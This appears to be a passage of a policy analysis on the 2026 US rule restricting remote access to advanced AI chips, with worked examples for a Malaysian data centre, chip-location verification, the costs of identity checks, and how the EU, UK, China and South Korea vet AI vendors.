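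The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires three groups to get licences. Exporters need one before shipping chips to a data centre they know will pass the threshold. The owner or operator of chips already abroad needs one before starting to provide that much computing to covered companies. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then isn't enough.

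BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking nothing. It has to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't answer or can't, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. In practice, then, an operator that wants to buy more chips needs to find out:

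- who signed the contract and who benefits from the computing;
- where the customer's ultimate parent is, and who controls the customer;
- whether the customer is training or supplying models for somebody else;
- how much computing each covered customer can use, including at connected sites;
- whether any of this has changed since the last check.

The third question is the hardest to answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get such information, and that customers may have to rewrite theirs. A model company at least sees its customers' prompts, but a data centre that rents out whole servers may see little more than how heavily its chips are being used.

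The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has an American parent and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS says chips sent to these countries are at higher risk of being diverted to forbidden buyers. At the same time, BIS formally repealed the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights that the government never enforced.

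### An earlier proposal and a doubtful retroactive claim

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement.

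That proposal covered a gap in the new rule. According to National Law Review, the rule's text does not apply to renting a foreign company chips in a US data centre, because those chips have never left the country. Other export controls may still apply, depending on what the customer does. It is odd that renting to the same Chinese subsidiary may require more paperwork from a data centre in Malaysia than from one in Virginia, although American investigators could get the Virginia company's records much more easily.

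BIS may also lack the legal power for parts of the rule. Like the June letter to Anthropic, the rule departs from the bureau's older advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS supported to gain power over such services. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

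BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It now reads those words to cover a data centre where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the computing, and tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Applying this reading to past rentals looks like the weakest part of the rule, because an operator that relied on the bureau's published advice has a fair complaint.

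### A Malaysian data centre and a Chinese subsidiary

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s. Since March 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to a company registered in Singapore, which uses them to train language models. The Singapore company belongs to a group headquartered in Hangzhou.

1. **The customer.** The rule covers a company "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" China, so the Singapore registration makes no difference.
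2. **The amount.** The customer has access to 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold.
3. **The use.** Training a language model doesn't qualify for the exemption for recommender systems.
4. **The date.** The rental began before the rule, so the operator must have a licence by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue. Had the rental begun in December, the operator would have needed the licence first, even though the chips were already in the building.
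5. **The older control.** The customer uses 25% of the data centre's computing, so it falls below the 50% test.

Under the rule, an operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, so it is unclear whether continuing would break the law or only cut off the operator's supply of chips. To buy more chips in the meantime, the operator would have to tell the seller about its Chinese-owned customer. The seller would then face two licence requirements, one because of the customer and another because the chips were going to Malaysia.

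Small changes to the example can alter the answer:

| Change | Licence under the new data-centre control? |
|---|---|
| The customer rents 700 chips | No, at 11.1 million TPP |
| It rents 700, and an unrelated Chinese-owned firm rents 100 | Unclear; the rule doesn't settle whether to add separate customers together |
| A Chinese company owns 40% of the customer | Unclear; it may depend on who controls the customer |
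| The customer has only Singaporean owners but is training a model for a Chinese company | Yes, if the operator has reason to know |
| An American company owns the data centre | Yes |
| The whole site has 600 chips, and the customer rents them all | No, but it fails the older 50% test |

The threshold in the first row counts access at one data centre, or at several that work together as one. A company that rents a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated operators could stay below it everywhere, and no operator would see the total. BIS could see more by comparing the exporters' records, but only if the operators traced the owners correctly.

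Enforcement also depends heavily on governments that did not write the rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has much to lose from either lax enforcement or a fall in Chinese demand. Singapore said it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent or violate" other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The United States has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

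### Checking where the chips are

Some proposals would check the chips instead of the customers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had described one method the year before. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* can't exceed

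d = c × t / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Johor is well within that distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, provided nobody has extracted its key, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Chips that are switched off or disconnected can't reply at all, so someone would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before an inspection is justified. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it, even though honest data centres might well do so.

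Cruder evidence, such as a site's power use, can also help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 4,000 of them at full power need 2.8 megawatts, excluding cooling. If a site declared that many chips but never used more than one megawatt, many of them would be idle or missing.

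None of this would have revealed anything about the customer in Johor, because the chips were where they should have been and the company from Hangzhou used them remotely.

| | Model users | Renters of computing power | Location of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The AI company or its reseller | The data centre, and the chip seller that supplies it | The chip maker, exporter or government |
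| Main evidence | ID, payments, prompts and patterns of use | Ownership, contracts and amount of computing | Timed replies, inspections and power use |
| What it finds best | A person or company acting under its own name | A large rental by a company with a traceable parent | Chips that someone has moved abroad |
| What it misses most easily | Someone using another person's identity | An intermediary training a model for someone else | A forbidden customer who logs in remotely |
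| Effect on private people | High | Usually low | Very low |

Regulators have started to combine these checks. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, which set conditions for exporting some chips to China, requires the Chinese buyer to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote users. This safeguard seems weak, because BIS would depend on a company in China to keep other Chinese companies off its servers.

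### What the checks cost honest users

An identity check links a person's name and face to everything they ask a model. Anthropic says that Persona stores the IDs and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't train its own models on them, and that it shares identity data with outsiders only when valid legal process requires it. But security agencies can use legal process, and an investigator who might once have obtained a payment card and a network address can now obtain a copy of a verified user's passport as well.

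The records are also worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. A foreign intelligence service would be more interested in a list of people OpenAI has approved to use hacking models, since many of them presumably protect important networks. Providers can limit the damage from a breach by asking for ID only where a model's abilities justify it and deleting the images after the check.

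Checks exclude some legitimate users by mistake. OpenAI admits that it removed some Daybreak Blue members' access because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of getting back in. Its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a complaint on the company's forum, describes a user who passed Persona's check in August 2025 and was still refused access. The complaint gives one side of a single case, and neither OpenAI nor Persona publishes error rates that would show how common such cases are.

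An impostor could use a detailed explanation to learn what to change. But OpenAI already tells members when the problem is their subscription or security key, and it could also say when a document is unreadable or a region is unsupported without helping impostors much. Daybreak isn't available everywhere, so a hospital's security engineer in an excluded country has to use a model that refuses more often, however qualified she is.

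The same check takes up a larger share of a small provider's revenue. Suppose tracing owners and keeping records takes one employee who costs $150,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a data-centre company that earns $3 million and 0.005% for one that earns $3 billion. The smallest operators avoid much of this cost because a site with 300 H100s can't exceed the TPP threshold alone. They still have to monitor the 50% test, which a single large customer could easily meet. A government that wants small firms to do better checks could offer them a shared ownership database, though it would have the same gaps as company registers.

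### The open-weight objection

One argument against identity checks is that they mostly inconvenience honest people, because a spy who fails Anthropic's check can switch to an open-weight model, which needs no account and far fewer than 758 chips.

The objection is strong for older abilities but weaker for new ones. If open models trail the public American frontier at hacking by about four months, as GLM-5.2 did, a check that keeps an attacker off the newest closed model gives defenders that long to use it first. Once an open model catches up, the check protects very little, and companies should be willing to drop it. But they have no obvious reason to, since keeping an old check is almost no burden and removing one could look careless.

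User checks may also slow the development of the open models. If the September advisory is right that Chinese developers trained on answers collected through disguised accounts, making those accounts harder to open would reduce one source of their training data. The size of the effect depends on how much distillation helps those developers, which is uncertain.

Downloadable models weaken checks on computing power less than they weaken checks on model users, because someone who downloads a finished model still needs chips to train its successor. But checks on computing power do little to stop someone who only wants to run the model or retrain it slightly, which can be done on a single server. The remote-access rule is therefore aimed at large laboratories, and a foreign intelligence service that wants a capable model to help with hacking can mostly ignore it.

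## How other governments vet AI vendors

The operators in Johor have to follow American rules, but governments outside the United States also decide for themselves which technology companies to trust. The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea do this in very different ways. Several countries restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, more than a year before the American orders. South Korea is the most useful of them to study because its privacy regulator investigated the company and published its findings.

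| | Who decides | Main evidence | What follows | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (proposed) | The European Commission, with a vote by member states | Risk assessments; who owns and controls the company | A ban from key equipment in critical sectors | Answer the findings, ask for an exemption, go to the EU courts |
| UK | A Cabinet Office minister, or the public body that is buying | Foreign control, technical weaknesses, what the vendor could reach | Exclusion from one contract or many | Answer a draft report, ask a court to suspend the decision, appeal |
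| China | The Cyberspace Administration | Test results for AI services; unpublished reviews for purchases | No public launch, or no sales to critical infrastructure | Correct the fault and reapply; little chance of overturning a security review |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator for the public; each ministry for its own computers | Analysis of where the app sends data | No new downloads until the company fixes the problem | Fix it, or refuse and go to court |

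### The European Union's high-risk suppliers

On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2. According to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’*, it would make the EU's voluntary advice on 5G equipment binding, because member states had applied it unevenly. The proposal is aimed mainly at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, but it covers "ICT components" in sectors such as energy, health and public administration. An AI model inside a power company's control software would presumably count as one.

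The text that the Council of the EU has published sets out this procedure:

1. The Commission, or at least three member states, asks national experts for a risk assessment, which they have six months to complete.
2. The Commission decides whether a foreign country poses a "serious and structural" risk. It looks for laws that make companies tell the state about software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, for a lack of independent courts, and for hacking campaigns run from the country's territory.
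3. It identifies the "key ICT assets", whose failure would cause serious disruption or leak data.
4. It lists suppliers that are based in the risky country or controlled from it, after letting each one respond.
5. It bans their components from the key assets. A power company that ignored the ban could pay up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

A listed supplier would also lose related public contracts and EU funding. It could ask for an exemption by showing "clear evidence" that the foreign state can't interfere. The Commission would have nine months to answer. If a supplier won't explain who owns it, the Commission may draw the least favorable conclusion about its ownership. American officials who depend on a vendor's own answers might want a similar rule.

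The Commission could also impose milder measures than a ban, such as outside audits, limits on sending data abroad, or a requirement that only staff vetted by national authorities run the system.

In late November, member states reportedly dropped the second step. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) attributes the decision to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the Netherlands had asked its partners to consider possible reprisals. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reports the decision, but all three rely on Politico, so they amount to one source. Regulators could still ban individual companies and would consider pressure from foreign states when assessing each sector.

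The change also affects step four, because the list there depended on the country decision in step two. Without a country designation, the original text allows a company to be banned only in "exceptional circumstances" that threaten at least three member states. If the final law relies on that exception, the Commission will need a separate case against each company, as American officials do under FASCSA. That would be slower, but fairer to a firm whose Chinese shareholder has no real influence. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the retreat a mistake. The Parliament still has to agree to the law.

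Member states also disagree about who should decide. At a ministers' debate on June 9, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted a larger national role, while Sweden supported European rules because the voluntary approach had produced a patchwork, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that several governments had already questioned the law's legal basis. The Commission treats the law as an internal market matter, but national security is the responsibility of member states. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court recently took a strict view of that division in a case brought by an Estonian telephone company.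 A Commission ban could therefore be challenged in court even if every government agreed that the supplier was dangerous.

### Exclusion and debarment in the United Kingdom

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 24, 2025, lets a British public body exclude a supplier from a single contract and lets a minister "debar" a supplier from many contracts.

The UK government's *Guidance* (2025) sets three tests for excluding a supplier from a single contract. The buyer asks whether the supplier could pose a threat, then whether it does pose one after considering the supplier's reply, and finally whether the risk justifies exclusion from that contract. Under the third test, an AI company might be excluded from a contract for a police database but not from one for a library catalogue. Most public bodies need a minister's agreement to exclude a supplier, which takes about two months. Government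 departments, which include many of the most sensitive buyers, must consult the Cabinet Office's National Security Unit for Procurement but can then decide alone.

Debarment is more elaborate. Under the Cabinet Office's *National Security Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026), the unit examines a foreign state's influence over the company, technical weaknesses in its products, and the sensitivity of the places and data it could reach. The company is told that it is under investigation and can offer evidence that it has dealt with the problem. It then sees a draft report, with any secrets removed, and usually gets at least ten working days to reply. If the minister decides to add the company to the debarment list, it has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision.

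Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* warns that a company that wins its appeal against debarment can't claim damages for a contract it lost in the meantime. The UK government's *Guidance Debarment* describes a procedure that allows the court to hear secret evidence with the company's side excluded.

Anthropic would have had a better hearing under these rules than it got from the Pentagon. A separate unit, rather than the official negotiating the contract, would have assessed the threat, and the company would have seen much of the case before the decision. But the Act doesn't define national security, so nothing in it clearly stops a minister from treating a model's trained refusals as a threat. Ministers must also ignore political considerations but may weigh diplomatic and economic ones, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, as when a minister spares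 a Chinese company to protect British exports.

The system has hardly been used. In June 2026, 16 months after the Act took effect, the Cabinet Office's *The National Security Unit for Procurement* still described the debarment list as blank until a minister first adds a company. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office in December 2025, said the government does not routinely comment on investigations (Parallel Parliament, *Contracts*, 2025).

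In August 2026 the UK government proposed a second, much more secretive power. Amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a vendor. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the government would have to name the company receiving the order but not the vendor, and it could cite security grounds to avoid consulting the vendor. A vendor that never learns of an order can't correct a mistake in it. The public might know that a water company had dropped a vendor without knowing which one, while other water companies kept buying from it.

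### British advice and the AI Security Institute

Britain also tries to make vendors safer before anyone has to exclude them. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre publish advice for young technology companies under the name Secure Innovation. The advice covers threats, premises and staff, products, partners and growth, and recommends making a board member responsible for security. A separate code of practice from January 2025 sets 13 principles for securing AI systems. Both are voluntary, which suits small startups, but a buyer can't assume that a vendor has followed them.

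The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release, with the developers' agreement. It is not a regulator and can't ban a product. After Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the technology department, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

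The people who test models and the people who investigate suppliers now work in the same department. The published debarment procedure gives the institute no formal role, but the institute's test results could help answer the question about technical weaknesses. A test showing that outsiders can easily hijack a vendor's agents would be better evidence than most of what a procurement team can find on its own.

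### China's published rules and reported ones

In China, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, under measures in force since August 2023. For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national one, required the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and could refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

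Unlike the NSA's benchmarks, these thresholds are public. But they mostly measure whether a model stays within the state's content limits, including political ones, so a model could pass while sending its users' data to a foreign intelligence service. The 2024 standard also called for companies to build on registered models, which kept foreign models out of public services. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China anyway.

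A different procedure applies when an operator of critical infrastructure buys technology that might affect national security. The operator applies for a review, and the Cyberspace Administration can also start one itself. In 2023, the Administration took less than two months to find that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had "relatively serious" security problems, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It never published the technical evidence, so Micron could have made much the same objection that China later raised against CSA2. At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, China called the EU's grounds for exclusion "highly unreasonable and arbitrary", in the words of Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

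China has made public only some of its limits on foreign technology in government. Since December 2023 it has published lists of processors and operating systems that it considers secure, and since January 2026 products made in China have had a 20% price advantage in government purchasing. Other limits are known only from the press. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal described a secret "Document 79" that required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. The published lists make both reports plausible but don't confirm them.

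China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase with no clear limit. It requires every organisation and citizen to support counter-espionage work. The US government offers partnerships to "willing" AI companies, but a Chinese company must help by law, so its own security is less separate from the state's. A foreign buyer therefore can't expect a Chinese vendor to promise that it won't help the state with this work.

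The same law lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. Rules from 2021 also require certain organisations to brief employees before foreign trips and interview them afterwards. No published rule singles out AI researchers, but The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If these reports are right, China is protecting its AI secrets partly by restricting travel by the people who know them. That makes recruitment abroad harder, but it also cuts researchers off from foreign colleagues and doesn't stop spies from approaching them online.

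### South Korea and the early restrictions on DeepSeek

In February 2025, several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, and the Personal Information Protection Commission got the company to suspend new downloads of its app. The commission then studied where the app sent data. On April 24 it reported that DeepSeek had transferred users' information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. This included what users typed, which the app sent to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

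DeepSeek said it had used the cloud service to improve security, and it stopped sending the prompts on April 10. The commission told it to delete the ones it had already sent and to translate its privacy policy into Korean. The app returned to the stores on April 28.

This is a better procedure than most because an outsider can see what the company did wrong and what it had to change. But the commission was enforcing privacy law, which DeepSeek could comply with and still store data in China, where the state can demand access. The app's return therefore gave the ministries no reason to unblock it.

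Other governments published shorter explanations:

| Country | Date | Measure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 30, 2025 | The privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | The company's answers about its data were inadequate |
| Taiwan | January 31, 2025 | Government agencies could not use it | Data might leak abroad |
| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Federal agencies had to remove it | An "unacceptable" security risk |
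| Czech Republic | July 9, 2025 | Public bodies could not use it | China's power to demand data |

The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally, without contact with the company's servers. The American civilian order has no such exemption.

### When the decision comes from Washington

None of these procedures would have warned an ally that Anthropic would switch off its two newest models on June 12, 2026, because of a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had not broken a promise to its foreign customers, and it wanted to keep serving them. The letter did not exempt allied governments, so as worded, it would have required a British official testing either model at the AI Security Institute to have a licence.

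CSA2 would not have helped much either. Its criteria for a risky country concern secret access and hacking, and none specifically covers a government that orders its own companies to stop serving foreigners. Governments have given such orders before. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's wartime access to commercial satellite images that Washington had been paying for.

Britain issued new purchasing guidance on June 19, a week after the letter and while the models were still off. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 025* (2026) concerns four sectors the government considers critical to national security, including AI. Mondaq's *Procuring With Strategic Intent And A Focus On National Security* explains that the guidance covers AI hardware, AI for critical infrastructure, and AI that handles sensitive personal information, usually where the AI is worth £5 million or more. Departments buying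 these must involve a lead department early and consider their dependence on particular suppliers.

In HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security*, ministers justified the guidance by citing the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Those reasons, and the fact that officials are unlikely to have written the guidance in a week, suggest it was not a response to Washington. It still gives departments a reason to ask what they would do if an American model became unavailable.

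Under the guidance, departments should also consider, case by case, whether to use the Procurement Act's national security exemption, according to Mondaq's *UK Public Procurement*. The Act's exclusion and debarment rules don't apply to exempt contracts, though buyers may still consult the debarment list. As a side effect, the most sensitive AI purchases could bypass the procedure Parliament created for dangerous suppliers.

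The EU's proposed CSA2 would let the Commission require companies in critical sectors to use more than one supplier. France and the Netherlands want the law to fit with the Cloud and AI Development Act, a separate EU initiative. As of early December, CSA2 was still under negotiation, so it offered no protection yet.

### Four ways to depend less on American vendors

British ministers favour domestic suppliers. British firms had won £5 billion in new contracts since March, according to the June announcement, and six British organisations are to develop AI tutors for schools. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, the French AI company. A letter like Anthropic's would not apply to a domestic vendor's own models, but it could still affect a British company's customers if the company built its product on an American model. Even Mistral trains on Nvidia's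 chips, which Washington also controls. Officials still have to inspect the product itself, and may do so less carefully when the vendor is domestic.

The June letter named only Anthropic, so a government that also used another company's models could have switched to those. Switching to another American vendor would not help if a wider order covered them all. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year for reasons of its own, and there is a 2% chance that Washington cuts off every American vendor at once. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each failure lasts all year.

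| Vendors | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One American | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9% |
| Three American | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ = 2.0% |
| Two American, one other | 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.05³ = 0.1% |

The second and third American vendors reduce the risk, but they can't bring it below 2%. Replacing one of them with a non-American vendor cuts it by a factor of about 18, provided that vendor doesn't rely on an American cloud. Switching would still take time, as it did when the Pentagon gave up Claude, even though the Pentagon chose the timing.

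Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded. The founder of Prem AI argues in TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* that a hospital should ask whether it could keep its AI system running after falling out with the supplier. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but the test is sensible, and a hospital with the weights, its own servers and someone who understands them would pass. However, many of the best open models are Chinese. A US ally that keeps one as a backup would be protected if Washington cut off its access to American models, but exposed to anything the developer may have hidden in the weights. That risk may be acceptable for translation or summaries on an isolated network, but such a model would be a poor choice for writing a power station's software.

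An ally could ask Washington for a treaty guarantee that it won't cut off access without notice, but recent experience is discouraging. The United States and Britain signed a technology agreement covering AI in September 2025. It wasn't legally binding, and by December the United States had suspended it during a trade dispute. Looser American export rules haven't given much protection either. In 2024 the Commerce Department removed most of its licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia, but the June letter applied to both countries.

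A binding treaty would probably contain an exception for national security, and no foreign court could make an American company switch a model back on. A modest treaty could still help by guaranteeing 90 days' notice, letting allied governments keep the versions they already use, and exempting named bodies such as the AI Security Institute from sudden licence requirements. In return, the US government would probably want a say in who uses the models, so British and Australian officials might have to pass an American check.

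The sensible answer depends on what the AI is used for. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters can keep an open model in reserve and would lose little by switching to it. An agency that defends networks with the newest American hacking models has no equal substitute, domestic or open. It would be worse off within days of losing access, so even an imperfect treaty is worth having.
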